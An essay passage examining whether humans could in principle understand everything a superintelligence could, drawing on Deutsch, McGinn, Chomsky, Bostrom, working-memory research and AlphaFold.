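Patel asked whether creativity might come in degrees. A cat that wants to open a door may climb onto a counter and jump onto the handle, though it has never seen another cat do so. This looks like a guess followed by a test. If cats have limited creativity, Patel said, humans might too. Deutsch replied that the cat's genes contain a sophisticated program for moving around in unfamiliar places. A wolf can chase a rabbit through a forest it has never seen, but it can't tell a story about a wolf, even though storytelling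 is easier to program. This is a plausible account of cats, but it doesn't rule out a mind that can create some explanations and not others.

It is also hard to tell when our ancestors crossed the threshold. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch argues that they did so before anatomically modern humans existed. They made clothes and campfires, and he thinks they could have learned such complicated skills from each other only by guessing what each action was for. On this view, some ancestors with smaller brains than ours could have understood quantum mechanics if they had grown up with the right teachers.

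Deutsch blames hundreds of thousands of years of almost no progress on cultures that punished anyone who tried something new. He has little direct evidence of how those cultures treated children. If he is right, a species can have explanatory universality and show hardly any sign of it for that long, so neither our success nor our ancestors' lack of it is a good test of his theory.

### Differences between people

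People differ greatly in what they manage to understand, which is surprising if everyone is a universal explainer. Patel said that between 21% and 24% of Americans scored at the lowest level of a national literacy survey and had trouble with tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driving licence. He asked whether one of them could have created the theory of quantum computing, as Deutsch did, just by wanting to.

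Deutsch accepted that brain damage could prevent a person from understanding some things. But he thought 24% of the population was far too many for brain damage to explain, so most of them must differ from him in software, which includes their knowledge, interests and culture. Some of his relatives had been forced to migrate and quickly learned languages they had never expected to speak. People who can't read a driving licence might also learn to do so if their lives required it. Someone who thought mainly in terms of pride and fear, rather than logic, would have to absorb much of a different culture before they could understand quantum computing.

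Patel replied that identical twins raised apart have similar IQs, with a correlation of 0.8, as we would expect if people inherited differences in their brains. Deutsch suggested that the cause might instead be something nobody has measured, such as how well adults treat a child between three and a half and four and a half. If adults unconsciously responded to a child's appearance, they would treat identical twins alike even in different homes.

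This is a bad explanation by Deutsch's own standard, because it is easy to vary. He could replace appearance with the child's voice, or age four with age six, and it would fit the twin studies equally well. In the dialogue with Walker, Pinker made the better point that genes can affect intelligence indirectly. A child who inherits a liking for books may spend more time in libraries and learn more. So the twin studies are good evidence that genes affect intelligence, but they don't show that some people's brains can't understand certain ideas.

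Deutsch doesn't need to deny inherited differences, because his theory allows people to differ in speed and memory. If one student can learn quantum computing in 1,000 hours and another learns a hundred times more slowly, the second needs 100,000 hours, or 50 years of full-time study. Both can understand the subject in principle, but hardly anyone in the second student's position would learn it.

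Patel's objection would be much stronger if some healthy adults could never follow some explanations, even with excellent teachers and unlimited time and paper. Nobody has tested this, and Deutsch could always attribute a failure to lack of interest. Even then, the incomprehension claim is about what no human could understand, so one person who followed a superior mind's explanation would refute it. But if some healthy people had such a limit, the ability to explain things wouldn't be all or nothing, and we would have less reason to think the cleverest people had no limit.

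### LeCun and Hassabis on human generality

In December 2025, two leading AI researchers had a similar argument in public. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun said on a podcast that people think of themselves as general, "but it's simply an illusion." His main example was chess, which he said people are terrible at because they can't explore enough possible moves or remember enough of them.

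Hassabis answered on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise somewhat, but he called brains "extremely general" and described both brains and large AI models as approximate Turing machines. He said such systems can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He was also more impressed by human chess than LeCun was, because people evolved to hunt and gather and still invented the game.

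Goldfeder, LeCun and their colleagues replied in February 2026 that it is far from obvious that brains are even approximately Turing-complete, or computationally universal. They argue that even if brains are universal, people have finite memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. We feel general, they argue, because we can't perceive our blind spots.

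A simple calculation suggests that there are things people can't learn. A machine with 60 switches and one lamp has 2⁶⁰ possible switch settings, or about 10¹⁸. If the lamp follows no pattern, the only way to know what it will do is to memorise a table with one entry for each setting. Reading the table at one entry a second would take about 37 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe. A brain that could store 10¹⁶ bits would have room for less than 1% of it. Nearly all possible tables have no pattern, so people can't learn most of them.

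However, a table without a pattern has no explanation, so someone who can't memorise it hasn't failed to understand anything, and a superior mind that memorised it wouldn't understand it any better. The calculation shows that human generality is severely limited if it means being able to learn every possible function. It is much weaker evidence against Deutsch, whose theory is about explanations. To refute him, LeCun would need an explanation that no human could follow.

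As LeCun describes it, chess isn't such a case, because he attributes our weakness to speed and memory, and Deutsch already accepts that machines can have more of both. Chess does count against the ceiling claim, because it shows that a machine can use speed and memory to do something no unaided human can. Hassabis also expects machines to achieve far more than people have. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity* quotes his prediction that AI will be "10 times the industrial revolution at 10 times the speed". He can believe this while calling the brain general, because two minds that can learn the same things may learn them at very different speeds.

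Hassabis's claim also goes further than computational universality. A universal machine can run any program someone gives it, but Hassabis says a general system can learn anything computable, so it has to find the program itself. Deutsch makes the same distinction in the dialogue with Walker, where he tells Pinker that a universal machine mainly lacks knowledge, because someone still has to work out how to program it for each task.

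### What survives of Deutsch's thesis

Deutsch's thesis fails for unaided humans. A brain has finite memory, so it can't complete some computations without paper or other external memory, however long it runs. It may also be too small to hold some explanations.

With aids, humans can in principle carry out any computation that another mind can. This is the best-supported part of the thesis, and it rules out one version of Rees's worry, in which aliens have hardware that no human technology could imitate. But people might carry out a computation and understand very little of it, like the man in Searle's room.

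It is also possible that aided humans can in principle understand everything that any other mind can. They might learn any explanation, as Hall could learn Mandarin, if they had enough time and were willing to change their brains when necessary. Nobody has found an explanation that some mind can follow and no human ever could, but this is weak evidence because we have never met a superior mind that could offer us one. Deutsch gives good reasons to keep looking for explanations, but he doesn't prove that we can understand them all. His thesis also becomes less informative the more we have to change a person before she understands.

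In practice, even humans with aids may often be unable to keep up with a superior mind. Experiments take time, people die, and technology that could make a brain as fast as a computer doesn't exist. A superior mind could therefore understand many things that no living person would have time to learn, even if Deutsch is right about what people could learn eventually. His argument gives little reassurance to an engineer who has to decide this week whether to trust a machine's design.

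## The argument that some truths are closed to the human mind

Deutsch's opponents include several philosophers who think that evolution gave us one particular kind of mind, and that it can't grasp some truths. Their main idea is cognitive closure. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), Colin McGinn calls a mind closed to a theory if the ways it can form concepts don't allow it to understand that theory. Owen Flanagan called people who hold this view about consciousness the "new mysterians", a name still in use.

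McGinn calls a problem relatively closed if some kinds of mind can solve it and others can't. Arithmetic is an example, since people can do it and armadillos can't. A problem is absolutely closed if no possible mind could solve it. Only relative closure would support the incomprehension claim.

### Problems and mysteries

The linguist Noam Chomsky divides open questions into problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, and mysteries, which they aren't. In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding* (2014), he calls it a "truism" that mysteries exist, at least for anyone who accepts modern biology. The genes that make a human embryo grow arms and legs also prevent it from growing wings. If genes shape the mind too, those that make us good at some kinds of thinking should prevent others.

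Chomsky's example is a rat in a prime number maze, where the way out is to turn right at the second, third, fifth and seventh junctions, and so on through the primes. No amount of training will teach a rat this rule, because it has no concept of a prime number. He thinks a differently built intelligence might find our mysteries just as simple and wonder why we couldn't see the answers.

Jerry Fodor (1983) argued more generally that the structure of our minds limits the kinds of problem we can solve, and therefore what we can know. He called this "epistemic boundedness" and thought it was true of any mind, evolved or not, because every finite mind must have some structure. He concluded that there are bound to be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think", as quoted in The Conversation.

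These are good reasons to expect some limit, but they don't show whether other minds share it. A universal Turing machine has a fixed structure and can't compute some functions, but no other computer can compute them either. If human understanding is like that, Fodor is right that we are bounded and Deutsch is right that no other mind could understand more. Fodor's argument applies to a superior mind as much as to ours, so it can't show that the superior mind could understand anything we couldn't.

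Chomsky also replies to Deutsch, who thinks our progress in finding explanations can continue without end. He points out that something can be infinite and still leave things out. There are infinitely many English sentences, and none is Greek. So an endless series of better explanations might never include some true ones. But an English speaker can translate most of what a Greek speaker says. To show that a truth is closed to people, Chomsky would need one that nobody could translate into a thought a human can have.

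### McGinn's argument about consciousness

McGinn offers a specific example. Certain activity in a person's visual cortex makes her see yellow, and nobody knows how. McGinn believes there is an ordinary scientific explanation, no more miraculous than the explanation of how the liver makes bile, but that people will never find it. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Some natural property of the brain explains how it produces consciousness.
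2. People could discover this property only by examining their own experience or by studying the brain.
3. Examining experience doesn't reveal it.
4. Perceiving the brain doesn't reveal it.
5. Reasoning from what we perceive in the brain doesn't reveal it either.
6. So people can't discover it.

McGinn accepts the first premise because the alternative is a miracle. The third is plausible, since someone could attend to her toothache all day without learning that she had neurons. To support the fourth, he points out that our senses show us things arranged in space. A surgeon sees the brain's shape and colour, and a microscope shows her smaller shapes. He challenges readers to imagine anything visible in a brain that would make clear why the brain is conscious, and expects them to fail.

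The fifth premise is necessary because scientists often discover things they can't perceive. McGinn thinks they usually do so by extending what they can perceive, as when they imagined molecules as very small objects. They also introduce only what they need to explain their data. The movement of charged atoms through a neuron has a physical explanation, so a scientist who explains all such movements will never have a reason to introduce the property that links them to experience.

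This is the easiest premise to doubt. A researcher can record a volunteer's brain activity while asking him what he sees, so her data include reports of experience as well as physical measurements. McGinn could answer that she will find only correlations. That may be true so far, but correlations have led to explanations before. Breeders knew that offspring resemble their parents long before anyone knew how DNA causes this. Physicists have also introduced quantum states, which are not small copies of anything visible.

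McGinn himself says that mathematical concepts don't seem to depend on perception or introspection. He suggests that a mind that formed all its concepts without relying on either might solve the problem easily. People already form some concepts this way, so he needs to explain why they couldn't form the ones needed to solve it.

McGinn has a separate argument about bats, which navigate by echoes. People can't know what this feels like to a bat. McGinn thinks a complete theory of consciousness would include the concept of that feeling, so people couldn't understand the theory, even if they managed to explain their own experiences. But a theory might predict which animals have experiences, and how those experiences resemble each other, without conveying what any of them is like. Someone born blind, for example, can learn how the brain distinguishes red from green without knowing how either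 color looks.

If McGinn is right, greater intelligence alone wouldn't help, so a superintelligence might be stumped too. He writes that our descendants could have much larger frontal lobes and still be stumped if they formed concepts as we do. He suspects that the explanation of consciousness is fairly simple, because consciousness appeared early in evolution, well before language, which we understand better. Our skill at understanding moving matter may even make us bad at explaining minds.

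In May 2026, McGinn replied to a reader of his blog post *Mysterian News* that he wouldn't rule out AI solving the problem, because it lacks the biases of creatures with senses. He said we might not understand the solution, which would be a concrete example of the incomprehension claim. But today's AI systems learn largely from text and pictures that people produced, so they may have picked up some of the same biases.

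### Whether our ancestors' needs limit us

Steven Pinker reached a similar conclusion from evolution. Brains use a lot of energy, so natural selection doesn't produce more understanding than an animal can use. Our ancestors could have children without knowing what consciousness was or how the universe began. In a 1997 passage quoted in *The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020), Pinker asks why we should ever have expected such a mind "to comprehend all mysteries, to grasp all truths". He expects consciousness and free will to remain mysteries, according to The Independent's *From stone age to space suit*.

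Modern physics is a good test of this argument, because none of our ancestors travelled near the speed of light or handled a single electron. Yet phones find their position using satellites whose clocks run ahead of those on the ground by about 38 microseconds a day, as relativity predicts. Light travels about 11 kilometres in that time, so engineers had to correct for the difference. Quantum mechanics is even further from everyday experience, and its predictions are extremely accurate.

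Boudry and colleagues imagine alien anthropologists who visited Earth 40,000 years ago. The aliens note that humans evolved among medium-sized, slow-moving objects, and predict that humans will never understand curved space-time unless their biology changes. Human biology has changed little since then, but physicists now understand curved space-time. Pinker's argument would have led to the same false prediction.

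Evolution still gives no guarantee that we can understand everything. Our fingers didn't evolve to play the piano, but that doesn't show that nobody can play it, or that somebody can play every possible piece. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher goes too far in the optimistic direction when he argues that any world in which intelligent creatures evolve must be intelligible. A hunter needs to know where his spear will land, but he can know that without knowing why matter exists.

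A mysterian can reply that physics was never closed to us but that other subjects are. McGinn allows that the hardest parts of quantum theory and cosmology may lie just within our bounds. This reply fairly defends the bare claim that some truths are closed to us, because any mind could list its successes but not the truths it had never conceived. But a mysterian could give the same reply after every success. If someone explained consciousness next year, the mysterian could say that free will is closed to us instead. Physics shows at least that remoteness from our ancestors' lives doesn't by itself close a subject to us, so the mysterian needs some other reason to expect us to fail at a particular subject.

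One possible reason to think some truths are closed to us is that people have failed to find them for so long. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2022), in *Demystifying Mysteries*, note that the new mysterians largely repeat arguments from the nineteenth century. In 1872 the physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond declared that people would never know what matter and force really are, or how matter gives rise to consciousness. Physicists have since learned a great deal about matter, but consciousness remains very puzzling. McGinn calls such a long failure suggestive but not conclusive, which seems right, because the tools for recording activity in a living brain are much newer than the question.

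### Finding a theory and finding it intuitive

A tesseract is the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube, and probably nobody can picture one, but we can count its corners and edges. Moving a line sideways makes a square, which has four corners, and moving the square makes a cube, which has eight. Moving the cube in a fourth direction would double the number again to sixteen. Four edges meet at each corner and every edge has two ends, so a tesseract has 16 × 4 ÷ 2 = 32 edges.

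Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, argue that a scientific theory could be like this. They call a mind *representationally closed* to part of the world if it can't produce the true theory of it, and *psychologically closed* to the theory if it can't grasp it intuitively. This leaves four possibilities:

| Can people produce the true theory? | Can they find it intuitive? | Possible example |
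|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The tilt of the Earth's axis causes the seasons |
| Yes | No | Quantum mechanics |
| No | No | The true explanation of consciousness, according to McGinn |
| No | They find a false theory intuitive instead | Existing explanations of consciousness, according to McGinn |

Vlerick and Boudry think McGinn overlooks the possibility in the second row. McGinn claims we can't produce the true theory of consciousness, but his evidence is mostly about how confused we feel. In a later book he writes that the problem is "numbingly difficult" to make sense of and that "the head spins". People have felt that way about many theories that turned out to be true, so the feeling is weak evidence that we can't produce the theory.

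This criticism works against the fourth premise of his argument. McGinn rejects every spatial property of the brain because none would remove the mystery. But if the true explanation could leave us baffled, it might be a spatial property, and neuroscientists might find it.

The fifth premise is about which concepts scientists can form, not how they feel, so it needs a separate answer. McGinn had also given the second row some thought. In 1989 he considered whether we might have the explanation and still be baffled, because we know the brain through our senses and experience through introspection. He doubted that we would stay baffled if God gave us the answer, but quantum mechanics suggests that we might. Vlerick and Boudry accept that they have shown only that McGinn hasn't established that consciousness is closed to us, and not that any particular truth is open.

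A mysterian could reply that a theory nobody can make sense of doesn't give us understanding, however well it predicts. The Conversation mentions the supercomputer in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, which calculates that the answer to life, the universe and everything is 42. No one knows what this means, so its builders understand life no better than before.

Chomsky's history of physics supports this reply. Galileo and his contemporaries thought they understood something only if a craftsman could in principle build a machine that did the same thing, with parts that pushed each other. Newton's gravity acts across empty space, without contact. Newton called this "so great an Absurdity" that no competent thinker could believe it. Later physicists got used to it, but in Chomsky's view they never came to understand how matter could behave this way. They lowered their goal from understanding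 the world to understanding theories about it. Einstein later replaced Newton's force with curved space-time, which can't be built as a machine of pushing parts either.

The reply is right that having the equations isn't enough. Someone who could only put numbers into them would be like the man in Searle's room. Vlerick and Boudry say that understanding a subject requires a connected set of accurate ideas about it. Boudry and colleagues describe how physicists learn to do more than calculate. A beginner in quantum mechanics has to trust the mathematics and work out even trivial results, while an expert can often tell that an answer is wrong before doing the calculation.

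If understanding requires only that skill, experts do understand quantum mechanics, at least in part. They may not if it also requires a feeling that nature had to be this way, but people can have that feeling about false theories, as they did for centuries about the Sun going round the Earth, so it is a poor test of understanding. It would be more worrying if a superior mind gave us a theory that we could write down and use, but never with an expert's skill, even after a lifetime of practice.

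### What tools add

Mysterians usually ask what a single brain could understand. Chomsky accepts that instruments sometimes let us navigate as well as ants and bees, even though we can't do so unaided. Boudry and colleagues think people can go beyond their unaided abilities in thought generally, because they extend their minds with instruments, mathematics, metaphors and each other's help.

Metaphors can build on earlier metaphors. To explain how a planet stays in orbit, Newton imagined a cannonball fired from a high mountain. A faster ball lands farther away, and a fast enough ball never lands, because the ground curves away beneath it. Once people understood the solar system, Ernest Rutherford could use it to explain the atom, with electrons in place of planets. His model was wrong in important ways, but teachers still use its failures to introduce quantum mechanics.

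People also divide up the work. In 2015 more than 5,000 physicists co-authored a paper on the mass of the Higgs boson, and probably none of them understood every detail of the experiments. Boudry and colleagues say the scientists understand it collectively, and they cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who thinks it is a prejudice to assume that only individuals understand things. Their claim is reasonable if each physicist can question the others and follow their answers. It is less convincing if nobody can see how the parts fit together, because then there might be something no human understands, even though every part has its expert.

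These tools are more powerful in combination. Ten tools can form 1,023 combinations, and twenty can form more than a million, even if we ignore order. People also keep inventing new ones. Boudry and colleagues therefore argue that anyone who calls a problem permanently unsolvable must show that no combination of present and future tools would bring us closer to a solution. They think McGinn can't show this without contradicting himself, because he would have to know what consciousness is, how the human mind works and why the two don't match, but he says the nature of consciousness is beyond us.

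However, a proof can sometimes rule out every combination without examining each one. For about two thousand years, mathematicians looked for a method of dividing every angle into three equal parts with only a compass and an unmarked ruler. In 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that there isn't one, and he didn't need to find a way of dividing the angle to do so. Each step with these tools produces lengths that can be calculated from earlier lengths using arithmetic and square roots, and dividing a 60-degree angle into three requires a length that no series of such steps can produce.

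The fifth premise of McGinn's argument has a similar form. If every method of reasoning from spatial data led only to more concepts of the same kind, no combination of methods would help. So he could in principle meet the demand by proving that every method has this limit, without knowing the explanation of consciousness. But he considers only a few ways of forming concepts and doesn't show that the others are limited in the same way.

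The demand also applies only to people who name a particular problem. Chomsky can say that there are probably some mysteries without proving that consciousness is one. Someone who claims that humans can solve every problem has at least as much to prove. Boudry and colleagues accept that we may never fully understand some parts of reality, and conclude only that it is too early to say which.

### Whether stating a question is enough

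Comparisons with animals overlook that people can understand questions they can't yet answer, an important difference that Dennett pointed out in a debate described in The Conversation. A dog can't work out whether there is a largest prime number, but it also can't understand the question. People can, so they were able to look for an answer. Multiplying the primes 2, 3 and 5 together and adding 1 gives 31. None of the three divides 31 exactly, so there must be a prime that isn't on the list. The same method works for any finite list of primes, so there is no largest one.

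According to Dennett, anyone who states a question that we supposedly can't answer has created a topic for research, and the research may prove them wrong. This is a good objection to equating our position with a dog's or an ape's, because we can state at least some of the questions that mysterians call unanswerable, discuss them, and replace them with better ones.

But we may not be able to answer every question we can state. McGinn imagines a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it has perceived, as the philosopher David Hume thought human minds do. It could notice that heating a sealed container of gas raises the pressure, and wonder why. It could never find out, because the answer involves molecules, which it can't perceive. Young children are often in this position too, as when they ask why the Moon doesn't fall down.

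So it is coherent to suppose that a mind could understand a question and be closed to the answer, but a real case is harder to find. Children aren't one, because they grow up. McGinn suggests that dogs and monkeys may have minds of the kind Hume described, but they don't ask questions about gases. The question of which computer programs run forever doesn't provide a case either, because no computer of any kind can always answer it.

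We may also have failed to state the question about consciousness properly. McGinn says that our sense of the problem goes beyond our ability to put it clearly. Vlerick and Boudry suggest that this may be because the question rests on a mistake, like the question of how an eternal soul enters the body. If so, there might be no answer that lies beyond our understanding.

Dennett's objection doesn't cover truths that no human could even ask about. The Conversation argues that we can't say anything about these, and calls it arrogant to presume that some will always remain unknown. It is just as bold to presume there are none, because we might be as unaware of our limits as the hypothetical *Homo erectus* was of his.

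### A wall or a swamp

Mysterians often write as if science will reach a point it cannot pass. Boudry and colleagues think it is more likely to slow down, with each step taking more effort than the last but no step being impossible. They quote the physicist Max Planck, who observed that every advance in science makes the next task harder.

Suppose the first discovery in a field takes a year, and each later one takes 10% longer than the one before. The fiftieth will take more than a century. Discoveries never stop, but eventually hardly anyone will live to see the next one. A mind that worked a thousand times as fast would get about 72 discoveries further before it slowed to the same pace. People could in principle make all the same discoveries, but in practice they would run out of time.

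Researchers in a field couldn't easily tell which of these limits they were approaching. Even if the explanation of consciousness is closed to us, neuroscientists could go on finding more precise correlations between brain activity and experience for centuries. McGinn says that the deeper scientists probe into the brain, the further they seem to get from consciousness. So neither continued progress in neuroscience nor a slowdown would show whether he is right.

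If doubling the number of researchers doubled the speed of their work, the field in the example would make about seven more discoveries before it slowed to the same pace. If the field had hit a wall, the extra researchers would bring it no closer to the answer. Even this difference is hard to test, because a breakthrough may need a new idea rather than more work, and a field can seem completely stuck until someone has that idea.

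## Whether a mind could differ from ours in kind

If people could never answer a question, a mind that thinks as we do but faster couldn't either, so answering it would take a mind that differed from ours in kind. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, applied this idea to a dog, asking whether its mind, run enormously fast for a thousand years, would reach any human insight. He clearly expected that it wouldn't, though he allowed that cleverly rewiring the dog's mind first might change the result.

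The dog is held back by having no teacher or books as well as by its brain. A human baby who spent a thousand years alone would probably not work out calculus either. A fairer test would give the dog a patient teacher. The psychologist John Pilley taught his border collie, Chaser, the names of more than 1,000 toys in about three years. At that rate she would have learned some 340,000 names in a thousand years, far more words than most English speakers know. But knowing more names probably would not have helped her follow the proof that there is no largest prime, so she seems to lack something other than time and memory.

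Two minds differ in kind if the stronger one understands at least one thing that the weaker one would never understand, however much time and storage it had. They differ only in speed and storage if the weaker one could understand each thing the stronger one does, given enough time and storage for that thing, even if the amount needed is enormous and grows from one idea to the next. Circuits made only of AND and OR gates differ in kind from circuits that also have NOT gates, because no number of extra AND and OR gates can replace a NOT gate.

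Storage here means somewhere to keep information, such as paper. It doesn't include working memory, because the number of things a mind can relate to each other at once is part of how the mind works. If extra working memory counted as storage, the definition would exclude one of the few specific differences anyone has proposed.

### Faster, larger and better minds

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes three forms a superior mind could take. A *speed superintelligence*, like Vinge's weak superhumanity, can do everything a human mind can do, only much faster. Nobody could read more than a small fraction of what it produced. But a human mind could have had each of its ideas, so a person who studied one could in principle follow it.

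A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds that together perform vastly better than any existing group. Suppose a million programs of human ability design a power station. An engineer could question the program that designed a turbine blade and understand its answers. She might still not understand why the whole design works, and perhaps none of the programs would either. With unlimited time she could do each program's job herself, but like the man in Searle's room, she might do all the work without understanding what it achieved.

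A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly better at thinking. Bostrom compares its advantage over us to our advantage over elephants, dolphins and chimpanzees. He also points out that some people who are normal in most other ways can't recognise simple tunes. There may similarly be abilities that no human has ever had.

A quality superintelligence is the most likely of the three forms to differ from us in kind, but it might not, since it could have far better ideas than ours and still be able to explain each of them to us. Bostrom argues that each form could in time build the others, so the other two could also lead to a quality superintelligence. For example, a mind that began as a fast copy of a human one might design a successor that no human could understand.

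### How many things a person can relate at once

One mind might think better than another because it can hold more items at once, an ability psychologists have measured in people. In 1956 George Miller suggested that the limit is about seven. Later estimates are mostly lower, and *The Magical Mystery Four* puts the central memory store at three to five meaningful items in young adults. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* describes a dispute over the figure. Juan Pascual-Leone thinks four is too low because it leaves out the effort of applying a procedure to the items. Nelson Cowan replies that the tests behind the higher figure give people time to rehearse or group items.

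Holding items in mind is easier than working out how they affect each other. Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998), in *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*, give the example of choosing a restaurant. The choice may depend on how much money you have. It may also depend on how important the occasion is, but more so when you have plenty of money. Hunger might make you extravagant, but only if you aren't really poor. Each new factor changes the effect of the others, so you can't consider them one at a time.

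Graeme Halford, Rosemary Baker, Julie McCredden and John Bain tested the limits of people's ability to solve such problems in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005). They showed bar graphs of invented results on everyday topics to 30 academics and graduate students who were used to interpreting this kind of data. Each participant had to complete sentences to describe the graphs correctly.

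One topic was cakes. Suppose people rate fresh cakes 2 points above frozen ones when the cakes are chocolate, and 6 points above when they are carrot. The preference is 4 points stronger for carrot, so freshness and flavor interact. If that difference is 4 points for plain cakes but only 1 point for iced ones, three variables interact, and describing the interaction means comparing differences between differences. A fourth variable could change the effect of icing, and a fifth could change the effect of the fourth.

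Each extra variable doubles the number of bars, so two variables need four bars and five need 32. People might therefore do worse just because they have more to read. To control for this, the researchers compared one four-variable problem with a pair of three-variable problems that had the same total number of bars.

*How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005) reports that participants were significantly slower and less accurate with four variables than with three, and did no better than chance with five. Their confidence also fell, and some said things like "I kept losing information". The researchers concluded that four variables are about the limit, even for experts.

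The exact number depends partly on how one counts. In 1998, Halford and colleagues counted the outcome as a variable, which would make the four-variable cake problem a five-variable one. They also asked experienced academics and graduate students which was the most complex interaction they could interpret with confidence. Ten said two-way, 14 said three-way and six said four-way. They therefore called the limit soft. A sample of 30 people can't settle whether a few exceptional people could manage five.

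Other findings suggest that the ability is central to reasoning. In *Separating Cognitive Capacity from Knowledge*, Halford, Cowan and Andrews (2007) propose that the limit on how many items working memory can hold is related to the limit on how many connections between items reasoning can handle. *Relational Integration and Attentional Control Are Crucial to Fluid Intelligence Together* describes tests in which people look for three numbers that fit a rule: all the same, in ascending order, or all different. To confirm that 2, 9 and 5 are all different, people have to combine three comparisons. They are less accurate on the more complex rules, and their accuracy on those rules is more closely related to their general ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

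The limit also rises as children grow up. According to *Genetic Basis of a Cognitive Complexity Metric*, most two-year-olds can relate two things, most five-year-olds can relate three, and young adults can relate four. If being able to relate one more thing helps turn a five-year-old's reasoning into an adult's, a mind that could relate forty might reason in ways that we can't. But children also gain knowledge and self-control over those years, so the higher limit may explain only part of the improvement.

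Halford drew a much bolder conclusion in the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005). He said that people can conceive of at most four dimensions, and that if the world had five, "we would not be able to understand it." This doesn't follow from the experiment. The method that gives a tesseract's corners and edges also works for a five-dimensional cube, which has 32 corners and 80 edges, and people can use it without picturing the cube.

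### Chunks, steps and notes on paper

People think about far more complicated things than cakes, largely by *chunking*, which means treating a group of items as one, as when the letters *c*, *a* and *t* become "cat". Halford and colleagues use the example of speed, which relates distance to time but appears on a driver's speedometer as a single number. The driver can also treat acceleration, the change in speed over time, as a single quantity, and then define force as mass times acceleration. In this way she can build very complicated ideas without relating more than four things at once.

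The drawback is that she can't see the relations inside a chunk while she is using it. A speedometer reading of 60 kilometres an hour doesn't show how speed depends on distance and time, so she has to think about both again to see that covering the same distance in half the time would double her speed. Chunks also take time to learn. The cake problems were hard partly because the data were invented, so nobody had ready-made chunks for them.

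People can also break a problem into steps. The 1998 paper borrows a puzzle from the psychologist John Sweller. If five days after the day before yesterday is Friday, what day is tomorrow? This is surprisingly hard to do in your head, but on paper you can split it into steps that each relate only two or three things. The day before yesterday is today minus 2, so five days after that is today plus 3. If that is Friday, today is Tuesday and tomorrow is Wednesday.

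The notes only store the result of one step while you do the next. Objects can do the same for young children. Glenda Andrews and Halford gave children clues about a tower of blocks, such as "red above green" and "green above blue". The children found it easier to build the tower than to predict whether the red or the blue block would be higher. They could build it using one clue at a time, because the blocks already in place recorded the earlier clues, but to make a prediction they had to combine the clues in their heads.

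Some relations can't be split into simpler ones without losing information. Suppose John plays tennis at the school and soccer in the park, while Mark plays soccer in both places. If you recorded this in two lists, one of who plays which game and another of where each game is played, you could wrongly infer that John plays soccer at the school. To avoid this mistake, you have to record person, game and place together. You can still write each combination on its own line, but with many factors the number of lines may become enormous.

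A relation can be simple even if it is hard to split up. Imagine a lamp with ten switches that lights whenever an odd number of them are on. You can't tell whether the lamp is on from the positions of only nine switches, because all ten matter together. Yet anyone can understand the rule, and can predict the lamp by going along the row and remembering only whether the number of switches on so far is odd or even. The lamp is therefore within human understanding, although Halford's experiment might seem to put a relation among ten factors far beyond it.

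A person with enough paper and time can apply any rule that a computer can, so paper removes the limit on what people can work out. It removes the limit on what they can understand only if they can summarise what the steps do. The lamp's rule can be summarised in one sentence, but the circuit for some other rule might have a million gates and no summary that anyone could hold in mind.

Finding the steps is also difficult. Halford and colleagues argue that planning them requires seeing how the parts of the task are related, so someone who can't see this may need a teacher. This hinders discovery more than following an explanation, since a superior mind could plan the steps for us. It could also word the explanation more clearly. Halford and colleagues' sentence "The boy the girl the man saw met slept" is almost unreadable, but most people would immediately understand "A man saw a girl, the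 girl met a boy, and the boy slept."

### Protein folding as a test

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Each amino acid can affect where others end up, and a chain of 300 has 44,850 pairs. No biologist can reliably predict a complicated protein's shape by thinking about it. In a 2020 competition, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted about two thirds of the shapes roughly as accurately as laboratory experiments measure them.

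AlphaFold 2 first compares the chain with related chains from other organisms. If two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often occurs alongside a mutation in the other that maintains the fit, so positions that change together are probably close. The program then checks pairs against each other. For example, if *A* is close to *B* and *B* is close to *C*, then *A* and *C* can't be far apart.

A person can easily relate three positions in a protein chain, but a chain of 300 contains about 4.5 million sets of three. Checking each set once, at one per second, would take 52 days without sleep, and AlphaFold 2 revises its estimates dozens of times. It also uses tens of millions of numbers that it learned from known proteins, and nobody can say what each one contributes. A biologist with enough paper could do all the same arithmetic, so AlphaFold 2's success shows a difference in speed and storage,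 but the biologist might still not understand why the protein folds as it does.

People understand a good deal about the finished shapes. Myoglobin, which stores oxygen in muscle, is a chain of about 150 amino acids. Biochemists describe it as eight coils packed around the part that holds the oxygen, which reduces 150 items to nine. Descriptions like this leave out details that can matter. In sickle-cell disease, a change to a single amino acid in one of haemoglobin's chains makes the molecules stick together. Biochemists explained this by looking at the individual amino acids and finding that the new one fits into a pocket on a neighbouring molecule.

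Protein folding would be evidence of a difference in kind if some protein folded as it does because of hundreds of interactions that no set of chunks could summarise. Such proteins may exist, but we can't find out from accurate predictions, because a program can predict a shape equally well whether or not the reasons for it have a short summary.

### Whether a smaller mind can understand a larger one

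Yampolskiy has tried to show more generally that a superintelligence would make some decisions we couldn't understand. One of his arguments is based on the fact that some machines are too simple to recognise patterns that more powerful machines can. For example, a machine that can store symbols only in a pile, and can reach only the top one, can still check that a string consists of some *A*s followed by the same number of *B*s. It adds a symbol to the pile for each *A* and removes one for each *B*. But it can't also check that an equal number of *C*s comes next, because it has already emptied the pile it was using to count.

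Adding a second pile would help, but a taller pile and more time wouldn't, so the two machines differ in kind by the exact definition. But a machine with two piles can compute anything that a universal Turing machine can, and so can a person with enough paper. Yampolskiy mentions theoretical machines that would compute more, but nobody has built one. So this argument supports only a difference in practice, as he accepts.

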